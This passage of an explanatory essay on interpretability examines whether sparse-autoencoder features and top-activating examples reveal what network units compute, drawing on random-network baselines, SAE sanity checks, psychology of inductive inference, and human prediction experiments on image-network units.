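A random network has learned nothing about the word "papers", but it receives the same embedding whenever the word occurs and applies the same random weights to it. The embedding stays in the residual stream, so the activations at "papers" have something in common in every layer. An SAE can learn a feature for that common part. The feature's top examples will all contain "papers", and its description will be easy to write and confirm. In the control, the word has a new embedding each time, so the SAE has no common part to learn.

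The mathematics is simple for a single layer without a nonlinear step. Suppose the input is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list with few nonzero entries, one for each word or topic present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. If "papers" was one of three active items before, it still is afterwards.

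Random networks may also make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word embeddings through a small random network, and an SAE could often represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. They leave open whether this effect or the structure of the text matters more in random transformers.

The paper's example features make repeated words a convincing explanation for why the examples look coherent. In the step 0 version of the largest model, one feature's top examples mentioned trainers at a tennis club, medical "task trainers" and Asics trainers. Another random model had a feature for "Stark", which was active on Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The explainer described this feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. But some features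 from the trained model look just as tied to words, such as one whose top three examples all contain "Economic Development".

Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, also attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest to describe and are plentiful in random networks. The thread also quotes an earlier test from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken and colleagues ran an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found features for "span", "file" and "nature", but couldn't make sense of features that weren't tied to one token. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the text alone provides.

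The invented oven unit looks vulnerable to this objection, because "degrees" is the most active token in every example. An SAE trained on a random network could easily have a feature for "degrees", and in a corpus full of recipes its top ten examples would be the same. A response to "gas mark 4" would be much better evidence of learning, because that phrase shares no words with a temperature given in degrees, so there is no particular reason to expect a random network to treat the two alike.

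### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomised the model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained model and fixed part of the SAE at random values. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They tested three baselines:

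- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- *Frozen encoder*: each feature responds to a random direction, and the SAE learns only a threshold and the decoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

This table gives results for one common type of SAE, with about 74,000 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative feature for a concept, such as a person's profession. "Editing" measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

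| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini describe 200 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which of 100 passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some baseline features responded to words about kindness, and others to expressions about future deadlines.

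The paper's claim that its baselines match trained SAEs holds only if we pick the best baseline separately for each test. No baseline in the table comes close on all three measures. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variation explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per SAE, so some of the differences that weren't significant may still be real.

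The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can move a feature a long way towards a real concept while staying within the 0.8 limit. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given concept, but a feature may not need that much similarity to be useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the scores modestly, to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

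The frozen encoder is a better test of example inputs, because its features respond to directions that never learn anything. Only about 30% of these features had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time, far below the 82% of random directions in BERT whose top sentences had a pattern. The two figures come from different models and tests, but one likely reason for the gap is that the descriptions had to predict weak responses as well as strong ones. If so, checking the whole range of activations makes coherence less likely to arise by chance, which raises the likelihood ratio.

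Korznikov and colleagues made similar comparisons for images, using trained and completely random SAEs on the image model CLIP. They put pictures from four levels of activation side by side for both kinds of SAE. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

The tests may be too insensitive to detect real differences between SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran standard tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. A difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least 0.016 on a description test or 0.035 on a probing test. By that rough guide, the 0.02 gap in descriptions is just large enough to be reliable, but the frozen decoder's 0.03 gap in probing is not. Chanin also built artificial data with known features, on which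 almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on a simple probing test, although the SAEs' true quality varied widely. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the tests, not judging SAEs.

### Choosing what to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many areas without allowing for chance. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should routinely run their methods on systems that can't contain what the researchers are looking for. In its example, a simple probe on a version of BERT with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

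Comparing a trained network with random ones needn't take much compute. A researcher can apply the same method to the trained network and 20 random versions of it. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all. Randomising one block tests whether training that block matters, and using a checkpoint from early in training tests whether the later training matters.

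Researchers can calculate the chance level for some scores. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for rules that predict where individual weights are active. A rule that applies at random to no more than half of the text would score at most 0.5 on average, and a weight needs a score of 0.75 to count as interpretable. When the rules were rescored on new text, scores that had been high by luck moved back towards chance. Scores fell more for ordinary models than for models with few nonzero weights, so the difference between them grew.

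### Features of the activations or features of the model

If a feature beats a random network's, training contributed something to it, but the model may still not use it in its calculations. In the post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argues that methods such as SAEs may find features of the activations instead of features of the model's computation.

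For the oven unit, suppose a model has one direction for cooking, a, and a perpendicular direction for temperatures, b. It represents a recipe as a, a weather report as b, and an oven temperature as a + b. Later layers use a to predict words about food and b to predict numbers, and nothing in the model responds specially to the combination.

An SAE with one feature for a and one for b can represent all three kinds of passage perfectly. But as in the absorption example, a third feature along (a + b)/√2 would lower the total activity, so the penalty tends to make the SAE add one if oven temperatures are common in the corpus. Its top examples will all be about oven temperatures, in many different words, and no random network would produce them. Yet the feature exists because the corpus often combines two things that the model handles separately.

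We can't tell from the activations which dictionary is right, because both reconstruct them perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem underspecification. Korznikov and colleagues show how serious it can be by testing four types of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Three types captured about two-thirds of the variation but found almost none of the directions. The fourth found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some directions were much rarer than others, as they are in real models.

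A defender of SAEs can reply that activations aren't a neutral copy of the data, because training determines which distinctions a model keeps. Heap and colleagues' entropy results show that this changes the features an SAE finds. This is a good answer to the view that SAEs learn *only* about the text, which one commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* comes close to when citing Apollo's post. But it doesn't answer the objection to the combined oven feature, because that feature also depends on what the model learned.

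Researchers can intervene on features to see whether the model uses them, but simply ablating the oven feature wouldn't reveal the problem. Ablation would remove both cooking and temperature, so the model would get worse at exactly the passages the description mentions. A better experiment would remove cooking and temperature separately. If the two effects add up to the effect of removing the combined feature, there is no reason to think the model treats oven temperatures as a separate concept.

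The objection matters little for detecting oven temperatures, but the combined feature would mislead someone trying to explain the model's computation or predict how the model handles a new combination, such as a recipe for ice cream in a heatwave.

Studying the weights directly would show what later layers read. However, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that methods which break a model's weights into components usually don't connect those components to the features in its activations, so it can be hard to say what a component is about. The paper proposes learning the components and features together and describing each component by the features it reads and writes. For the oven model, this could show one component reading cooking, another reading temperature and none reading the combination. Example inputs would still help us name the two directions.

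## What people infer from examples chosen for them

Someone who names a direction from examples has to generalize from a handful of passages to a short phrase. Psychologists have studied this step for decades by asking people to guess number rules, the meanings of new words and the blood types of imaginary animals. These experiments didn't involve neural networks, so applying their results to interpretability researchers is an inference. Those researchers also know more than most volunteers about how their examples were chosen. But they face the same logical problem, and simple arithmetic shows where it can mislead them.

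### Testing a rule only where it should work

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The rule, which he did not tell them, was "three numbers in increasing order". The students made up more sets of three numbers and wrote down why they had chosen each one, and Wason told them each time whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

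Most students began with a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up in twos", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so the answer was always yes. On their first announcement, six students got the rule right and 22 got it wrong. One student never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average, many of which conflicted with their own earlier ideas. The 22 had tried fewer than four on average, and 15 of them had tried none that conflicted with their ideas. In 18 of the 22 cases, the reason a student gave for the first set reappeared in the rule they announced.

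Students didn't always abandon a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In just over half of these cases, the student's next set of numbers still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One said first that the middle number was the average of the other two, and then that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. A researcher could do the same by changing a unit's description from "oven temperatures" to "heat settings for baking", which predicts nearly the same responses.

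But ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule got it right on their next attempt. They could abandon a wrong rule once somebody told them it was wrong. Wason points out that real life has no authority to do this, and there is none for descriptions of a network's units either.

People often cite this experiment as evidence of confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) argues that the students were following a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases where you expect the answer to be yes. Such a test can still prove you wrong. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed in "up in twos" would have found the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5. The strategy failed because Wason had designed the task so that every sequence that fit the students' guess also fit the true rule.

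To say when positive tests work, Klayman and Ha compare two probabilities. Let z⁺ be the chance that a positive test exposes an error, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does, where a negative test is a case that the guess excludes. If p(t) is the share of all cases that really have the property and p(h) is the share that the guess covers, then

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ · (1 − p(h))/p(h)

If the guess is about the right size, p(t) and p(h) are equal and the first two terms cancel. Positive tests are then better whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property.

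The invented oven unit is active on 20,000 of a million passages, or 2%. Suppose that someone's description also covers 20,000 passages, but only half of them activate the unit. Testing a random passage that fits the description reveals an error half the time. Testing a random passage that doesn't fit reveals one only about 1% of the time, because the unit is active on just 10,000 of those 980,000 passages. The positive test is therefore 49 times as likely to reveal an error. This is a good reason to use the tests described earlier, in which a language model writes sentences that fit a description and researchers check whether the unit responds.

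The argument fails if the description is much too narrow. "Oven temperatures" covers only 1,000 of the 20,000 active passages. If the unit responds to every oven temperature, the researcher is in the same position as Wason's students, because no positive test will reveal the mistake. A negative test would reveal it about 1.9% of the time.

A more efficient option in this situation is what Klayman and Ha call a positive target test, which starts from a case known to have the property and checks whether the guess covers it. For the oven unit, that means drawing a random passage from the 20,000 that activate it, 95% of which aren't about ovens. Reading top-activating examples is also a kind of positive target test, since the unit is active on all of them, but they all come from the end of the activation range where "oven temperatures" fits.

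The best choice of test also depends on which error would do more harm. Someone who wants to use the unit as an alarm will care most about misses, which positive tests can reveal. Unexplained responses matter more to someone who plans to switch the unit off and wants to avoid disturbing anything else, and negative tests and positive target tests can reveal those.

Klayman and Ha describe a slightly changed version of Wason's task that was much easier. The experimenters called increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of saying whether each set fit the rule. People tried even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both, and more of them found the answer. Similarly, describing both the passages that activate a unit and those that don't might help people interpret it, though a number puzzle is weak evidence for this.

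### How ten examples can seem conclusive

Someone who reads a list of examples has less control than Wason's students, who chose their own tests, but can learn something from what is missing. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, ask us to imagine a child who sees a Dalmatian and hears an adult call it a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. The child then sees three more feps, all Dalmatians. The word could still mean dogs, but "Dalmatian" now seems more likely, because seeing four Dalmatians and no other breed would be a suspicious coincidence if the word applied to all dogs.

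The mathematics behind this is called the *size principle*. If a category has K members and someone picks one at random, the chance of getting any particular member is 1/K. For n independent picks, the chance of getting a particular sequence is

p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

where X is the examples and h is the hypothesis that they come from a given category. The chance is zero if any example lies outside the category. Bayes' rule then multiplies p(X | h) by how plausible h was beforehand. A smaller category that still contains all the examples gets a higher score, and its advantage grows exponentially with each new example.

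Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about cooking, of which 100 give an oven temperature. Someone shows us ten sentences that activate a unit, and all ten give an oven temperature. If they are random picks from the sentences the unit responds to, the probability of this sequence is

- (1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰ if the unit responds to oven temperatures
- (1/1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰ if it responds to cooking in general

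The examples favour oven temperatures by 10¹⁰, or ten billion, to one. Even a reader who started out thinking that "cooking" was a thousand times more likely should end up ten million to one in favour of "oven temperatures". (The formula allows the same sentence to come up twice. If all ten must be different, the ratio is about 15 billion to one.)

Now suppose that the ten sentences are the unit's top-activating examples, and that if the unit does respond to all 1,000 cooking sentences, it responds most strongly to the 100 about oven temperatures. The top ten will then all be about oven temperatures under both hypotheses. If every set of ten from those 100 is equally likely to come out on top, this particular set is equally probable under both, so the ratio is one to one and the examples don't favor either description. A reader would have to look as far as the 101st sentence to see a difference.

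Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that any one place in the top ten goes to an oven temperature if the unit responds to cooking in general. If we treat the ten places as independent, the odds in favour of the narrow description are 1/q¹⁰:

| Chance q | Odds in favour of "oven temperatures" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 billion to 1 |
| 50% | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 90% | about 3 to 1 |
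| 100% | 1 to 1 |

At 10%, oven temperatures are no more common at the top than in cooking sentences as a whole, so the result is the same as with random picks. The list is identical in all four rows, so nobody can work out q from it. The value of q depends on how strongly the unit responds to other cooking sentences, which a top ten leaves out.

Reasoning by the size principle can be sound. It helps explain how children of two or three can learn a word from a few examples, without anyone telling them what the word doesn't mean. Xu and Tenenbaum report that three experiments with adults and children support their account over its rivals, and they note that the principle is only as reasonable as the assumption of random sampling. Researchers can meet that assumption by drawing their examples at random from all the passages that activate a unit. If ten passages drawn this way all gave an oven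 temperature, they would be strong evidence for the narrow description.

The principle also works only for someone who starts with a limited set of plausible categories. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if every possible set of objects were equally plausible, the principle would always favor the set containing only the examples. Readers therefore choose among categories they already have. These categories differ between readers, which may partly explain why the BERT annotators disagreed so often about random sentences.

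### Do people allow for the selection?

A reader who knows that a list contains only extreme cases could, in principle, correct for that. Navarro, Dry and Lee explain in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* that theories of learning have usually considered two extreme assumptions about where examples come from. Under *strong sampling*, which the size principle assumes, someone deliberately generates positive examples of the concept. Under *weak sampling*, examples turn up for unrelated reasons and the learner then finds out whether they belong to the concept, so more examples don't favour the narrower category. Top-activating examples fit neither assumption, because a program picks them for how strongly they belong to the concept.

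In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people take into account how examples were selected. They told 100 students about an unexplored island and showed them 20 small birds with "plaxium blood". Half the students heard that the expedition had time to collect only small birds. The others heard that it had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium. Everyone then estimated how many sparrows out of ten would have plaxium blood, and did the same for pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards.

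Students who thought the expedition had selected animals for having plaxium were less willing to conclude that other animals had it. The absence of owls from the sample suggests that owls lack plaxium if any animal with plaxium could have been included, but not if the expedition collected only small birds. Some students also saw five other animals that lacked plaxium. This lowered estimates mainly in the group told about the search for small birds, since the other group had already inferred much the same thing from the animals missing from the sample.

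A second experiment replaced the birds with rocks on an imaginary planet. Some of the 225 participants learned that a robot's claw could pick up only small rocks, and the others learned that its camera had found the first rocks to test positive. The explanation made no clear difference to people's judgments after two rocks, but it did after six and twelve, as the theory predicts.

The third experiment, with 789 people, gave the model less support. The model predicted that if large rocks were rare, their absence from the sample would matter less, so the two explanations of how the sample was chosen would lead to more similar judgments. Hayes and colleagues found no clear evidence of this in the main experiment or in three variations. People did use the information about how common the rocks were, but they didn't combine it with the explanation in the way the model predicted.

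The model behind these experiments extends the size principle by treating the examples as random picks from only those category members that could have passed the filter. It also gives the right answer for the top ten sentences. If only the strongest activations pass the filter, and those belong to oven temperatures under both hypotheses, then both hypotheses leave the same 100 candidates and the sentences don't favor either one.

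It's less clear that people would draw the right conclusion from a list of the ten inputs that activate a unit most. In the experiments by Hayes and colleagues, the filter was a simple yes or no, such as a positive test for plaxium. Someone who thinks of a top-ten list in the same way, as "things that activate the unit", may see no weather reports in it and conclude that they don't activate the unit. Their absence shows only that they activate it less strongly than the listed inputs do. The experiments suggest that people can take account of a filter, but they don't test whether people notice the difference between selecting inputs that have a property and selecting those that have it most strongly.

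People also differ widely in ways that averages don't show. *Training Sensitivity to Biased Samples in Inductive Reasoning* (Goswami and Hayes, 2023) cites earlier work in which only around half of the participants accounted for the effect of selection, while most of the others made the same judgments whatever they were told about it. In another study it cites, people who learned how the sample had been selected only after seeing it didn't adjust their judgments. If this applies to researchers, a website that displays a unit's examples should first explain how the examples were chosen, because a note underneath may come too late.

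Goswami and Hayes tried to teach people to consider how examples were selected, using a game in which some coloured balls contained prizes. In one version, the balls of two colours were stuck in the bag, so their absence from the sample gave no information about whether they contained prizes. In the other, the sample consisted of balls already found to contain prizes. Among 201 participants, those who had practised with the game took slightly more account of how examples were selected in new problems about pets, sports, transport and aliens. In a second experiment with 170 people, training helped only those who had shown little understanding beforehand.

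Klaus Fiedler, a psychologist who studies how people use samples, is more pessimistic. He argues that even when people read the content of a sample accurately, they ignore how the sampling has shaped it. For example, a disease might affect 10 people in a population of 1,000. Eight of the ten have a certain symptom, and so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. A doctor who examines ten patients and ten healthy people will typically find the symptom in eight patients and one healthy person. In that sample, eight of the nine people with the symptom (89%) have the disease, but in the whole population only 8 of 107 (about 7%) do. The doctor's sample gives a fair estimate of how often the disease produces the symptom, but it greatly overstates how often people with the symptom have the disease.

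People can easily make a similar reversal with top-activating examples, by treating the share of the strongest responses that are to oven temperatures as if it were how often oven temperatures produce a response. Fiedler's work concerns judgments about probabilities, and researchers thinking about neurons may be more or less careful than the people in those studies.

### Feeling that one understands

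A reader who has found a good phrase for ten examples will probably feel that they understand the unit. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, showed how unreliable this feeling can be. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how everyday devices work, such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Later they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and rated themselves once more. The ratings fell once people had to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

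The main measure is a change in people's opinions of themselves, which any hard writing task might cause by making people more modest. General modesty would also have lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of facts, procedures or stories, but overconfidence was much weaker in those areas. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms, where people can work out an explanation while looking at the object. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake this ability for knowledge they already have.

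A page of examples with the active words highlighted also shows the reader the explanation. This plausibly inflates confidence in a description, though the experiment involved objects such as zips, not lists of passages. The experiment also suggests a simple check. Before accepting "oven temperatures" as a unit's description, a researcher can hide the examples, write down what the unit should do on a dozen new passages, including some where the answer isn't obvious, and then run the model on them.

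### Choosing examples to teach

A good teacher selects examples to make learning easier. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) found that people's tendency to generalise further from varied examples than from similar ones depends on their assuming that a helpful agent chose the examples. A program that sorts passages by activation does not select them to help the reader learn, so a reader who treats its output like a teacher's selection may give too much weight to how varied the passages are.

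Researchers have tried to build the helpful selection into software, mainly to explain datasets and the decisions of whole models. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, start with prototypes, which are typical examples chosen to represent a dataset. They then add "criticisms", examples from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, they calculate

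w(x) = average of k(x, xᵢ) over the data − average of k(x, zⱼ) over the prototypes

where x is a candidate example, the xᵢ are the data, the zⱼ are the prototypes, and k measures how similar two examples are. If w(x) is far above zero, the data contain many examples like x and the prototypes contain few. If it is far below zero, the prototypes contain too many.

We can apply this to the oven unit by treating its top ten passages as the prototypes and all 20,000 active passages as the data. We set k to 1 if two passages are about the same subject and to 0 otherwise. Oven temperatures make up 5% of the data and all of the prototypes, so w is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. Football transfers make up 45% of the data and none of the prototypes, so w is 0.45. For court judgments and error messages, w is 0.25 each. By these scores, the list has far too many passages about ovens, and a passage about football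 would be the most useful one to add.

In a small pilot study by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, people were better at assigning new pictures of animals to groups when shown both prototypes and criticisms than when shown prototypes alone. The criticisms helped, but the pilot was too small to give a good estimate of how much. The method can find only what its similarity measure, k, can detect. If k treated all passages containing a number as similar, the method might not distinguish passages about football transfers from those about oven temperatures.

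Another approach models the learner. Yang, Folke, Shafto and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, choose examples by asking what a person would conclude from them:

P(show x) ∝ P(learner infers θ | x)

Here x is a set of examples and θ is what the person is supposed to learn, in this case how an image classifier will label a picture. A set scores high if a simulated learner reaches the right conclusion from it.

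In one study, people predicted which of two labels an image classifier would give. Without explanations, they assumed that it would agree with them. This is a sensible default for an accurate classifier, but it fails when the classifier makes a mistake. Examples chosen to explain the classifier moved people away from this assumption and improved their predictions. Whole pictures helped people predict the classifier's correct answers for unfamiliar categories, and highlighted regions helped them spot its errors for familiar ones.

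Choosing examples this way would be harder for a unit, because the teacher has to know θ. Researchers can run a classifier and record its labels, but they don't know a unit's meaning in advance. If they used their own description as θ, the method would pick the examples that best persuade people of that description, whether or not it was true. It would be safer to use the unit's activations over its whole range, which researchers can measure. The simulated learner would also have to resemble real learners, and the experiments on selection show that a model that corrects perfectly for sampling would describe only some of them.

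### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, checked whether people's ratings of how clear or helpful an explanation is predict how well it helps them anticipate a model's output. They tested several kinds of explanation for models that classify text or tables of data, including a prototype method that explains a decision by showing similar cases. In one test, people predicted the model's output for a new input. In another, called counterfactual simulation, they saw the model's output for an input and predicted its output for a changed version of that input.

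Few of the explanations clearly improved people's predictions. The prototype method was one exception. It helped in the counterfactual test, so examples can teach people how a model will react to a change. But people's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar gap when people judged the fat content of meals with an AI's help. Some explanations showed examples and others gave rules. People's trust in the system and their preferences between explanations didn't predict how well they performed. Results from tests in which people only had to predict the AI's answer didn't either, so even an objective test's results may not carry over to a different task.

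In these two studies, people were trying to understand the decisions of a whole system. The size of the gap could be quite different for a single unit, because it has no correct answer that a user can compare it with, and the person reading its examples is often an expert with plenty of time. Researchers have also run prediction tests for single units. Still, the studies give a reason to distrust a common kind of evidence, reports that a unit's examples look coherent or that a description seems convincing, because these judgments are close to ratings. A researcher who correctly predicts the unit's response to "bake at gas mark 4" has learned something about the unit, even if the description behind the prediction looked clumsy.

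## Whether examples help people predict a unit's response

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to inputs they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this for image networks by showing people a unit's example inputs and asking which of some new pictures activates the unit more strongly. They can check the answers by running the network, without anyone having to describe what the unit means.

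The scores need some care, because people who guess between two pictures are right half the time, and common sense can sometimes take them further. A rough correction is

k = (s − b) / (1 − b)

where s is the score with examples and b is the score without them. If people either learn the answer from the examples or do whatever they would have done anyway, k is the share of questions that the examples answered for them. When b is 50%, a score of 75% gives a k of 0.5. Real people also have hunches, so k is only a guide.

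### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They used InceptionV1, the network with the curve detectors, treated each channel as a unit, and averaged its activation over the whole picture. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the unit, and the other showed nine that made its activation as low as possible. Two new photographs appeared in the middle, and people clicked on the one they thought would also activate the unit strongly. They learned after each answer whether they were right.

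The examples were photographs in some trials and feature visualizations in others, but the two test images were always photographs. Ten people who knew about such networks answered questions about 45 units:

| Examples | Correct answers | k |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 0.84 |
| Feature visualizations | 82% | 0.64 |
| None | close to 50% | – |

When people answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster.

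A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, gave almost the same score as the first for photographs (91%) but only 72% for visualizations. When people saw only one strongly activating image and no low-activation ones, they scored 73% with photographs and 64% with visualizations. Experts did no better than beginners. In the first experiment, units that looked especially interpretable were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

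Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline, and were surprised when the photographs did best. Photographs have the advantage of looking like the test images. The researchers reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images, so natural images are the right test. That seems reasonable, but the resemblance also lets people match pictures without knowing what the unit responds to.

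The test pairs made matching easy. The researchers ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated each unit. The stronger test image came from places 91 to 110, and the weaker one from the bottom 20. The chance that two random photographs would include one from the top 110 and one from the bottom 20 is about one in 570,000. The researchers also measured activations before ReLU set the negative ones to zero. After ReLU, later layers receive the same value from the unit for the bottom images as for many others that merely fail to excite it.

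Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure how well people could do under the best conditions. They warn that the results may not carry over to less extreme images. They were also often surprised when participants got the answer right, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

### Covering part of the picture

With such extreme pairs, a wrong idea about a unit can lead to the right answer. For example, someone who mistook the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector would do well whenever the test image with the stronger response showed a clock.

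Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that is harder to pass this way. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. People had to say which copy activated the unit more.

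The researchers tested 18 units with 50 online participants for each kind of example. People scored 60% with no examples and about 67% with feature visualizations. They scored 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most.

People scored 60% without examples (b) and 67% with them (s), so k is only about 0.18. They could reach 60% without examples because networks trained on photographs of objects tend to respond to the objects. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63%, and so would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. People who saw examples scored about four percentage points higher than either rule.

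Lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. A separate group of online participants took the earlier two-photograph test and, as in the original, did better with photographs than with visualizations.

The square may explain part of the difficulty, because its size and shape were fixed and it couldn't always cover exactly what the unit responded to. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the picture, a square will have a similar effect almost anywhere. People tended to score higher when the effects of the two squares differed more. Scores also varied a lot between units. One that seemed to respond to yellow and black was fairly easy, while people did worse than chance on another.

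### How people can pass one test and struggle with the other

The scores of 92% and 67% are compatible. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs' eyes, but someone who has seen its examples believes it responds to dogs' faces. If they have to choose between a dog and a bus, they will correctly choose the dog. If they then see two copies of the dog, one with its eyes covered and the other with its muzzle covered, they will have to guess, because part of the face is covered in both. Someone with this sort of belief about every unit would score 100% on the first test and 50% on the second.

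A high score on the first test therefore shows that people can recognise the kind of photograph that strongly excites a unit, which is useful for finding more such photographs. The second test comes closer to checking whether the property people noticed causes the response, and the low scores suggest that they often hadn't identified the cause. The tests also used different units and different kinds of pictures, so we can't attribute the whole gap in scores to people's failure to identify the cause.

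Feature visualizations helped people no more than photographs did when they had to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's response. This is a particular problem for visualizations because their main advantage should be that they avoid the confounding in photographs. If that helped people understand what causes a response, we would expect visualizations to lead to better predictions on this task.

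### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 is a small, old network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph test on it and eight other networks. The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units, and 76,000 of their answers passed the quality checks.

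A network's size made little difference to people's scores. With photographs as examples, scores were around 80% for every network. None was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and two of the newer designs did slightly worse. Feature visualizations were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. One network had been trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input, which people had expected to produce clearer visualizations. That training made the visualizations more helpful, but photographs were still far better.

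People's confidence also matched their accuracy better with photographs than with visualizations. With photographs, people were right more often when they felt sure in almost every network, but with visualizations this was true of two networks at most.

The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks. They kept the same extreme examples but chose less extreme test images, at the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. ImageNet's training set contains more than a million photographs, so the stronger test image would rank below 10,000th at the 99th percentile, compared with about 190th in the easy version.

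Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where people who had seen visualizations did little better than guessing. For people who had seen photographs, scores kept falling as the test images became less extreme. Units that were easy to predict on the most extreme images weren't reliably easy to predict on less extreme ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues show people examples from one part of a unit's range and test them on another, which might seem unfair. They expect the examples and the harder test images to reflect similar behaviour, because the activations of the units they checked form a single smooth hump with no separate peak at the top. But a unit's activations can form a smooth hump even if it responds to different subjects at different strengths. The invented oven unit's 99th percentile is its 10,000th strongest passage out of a million, and most of the passages around there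 are about football. Someone who had read ten recipes would have no reason to choose a football passage over one that doesn't activate the unit.

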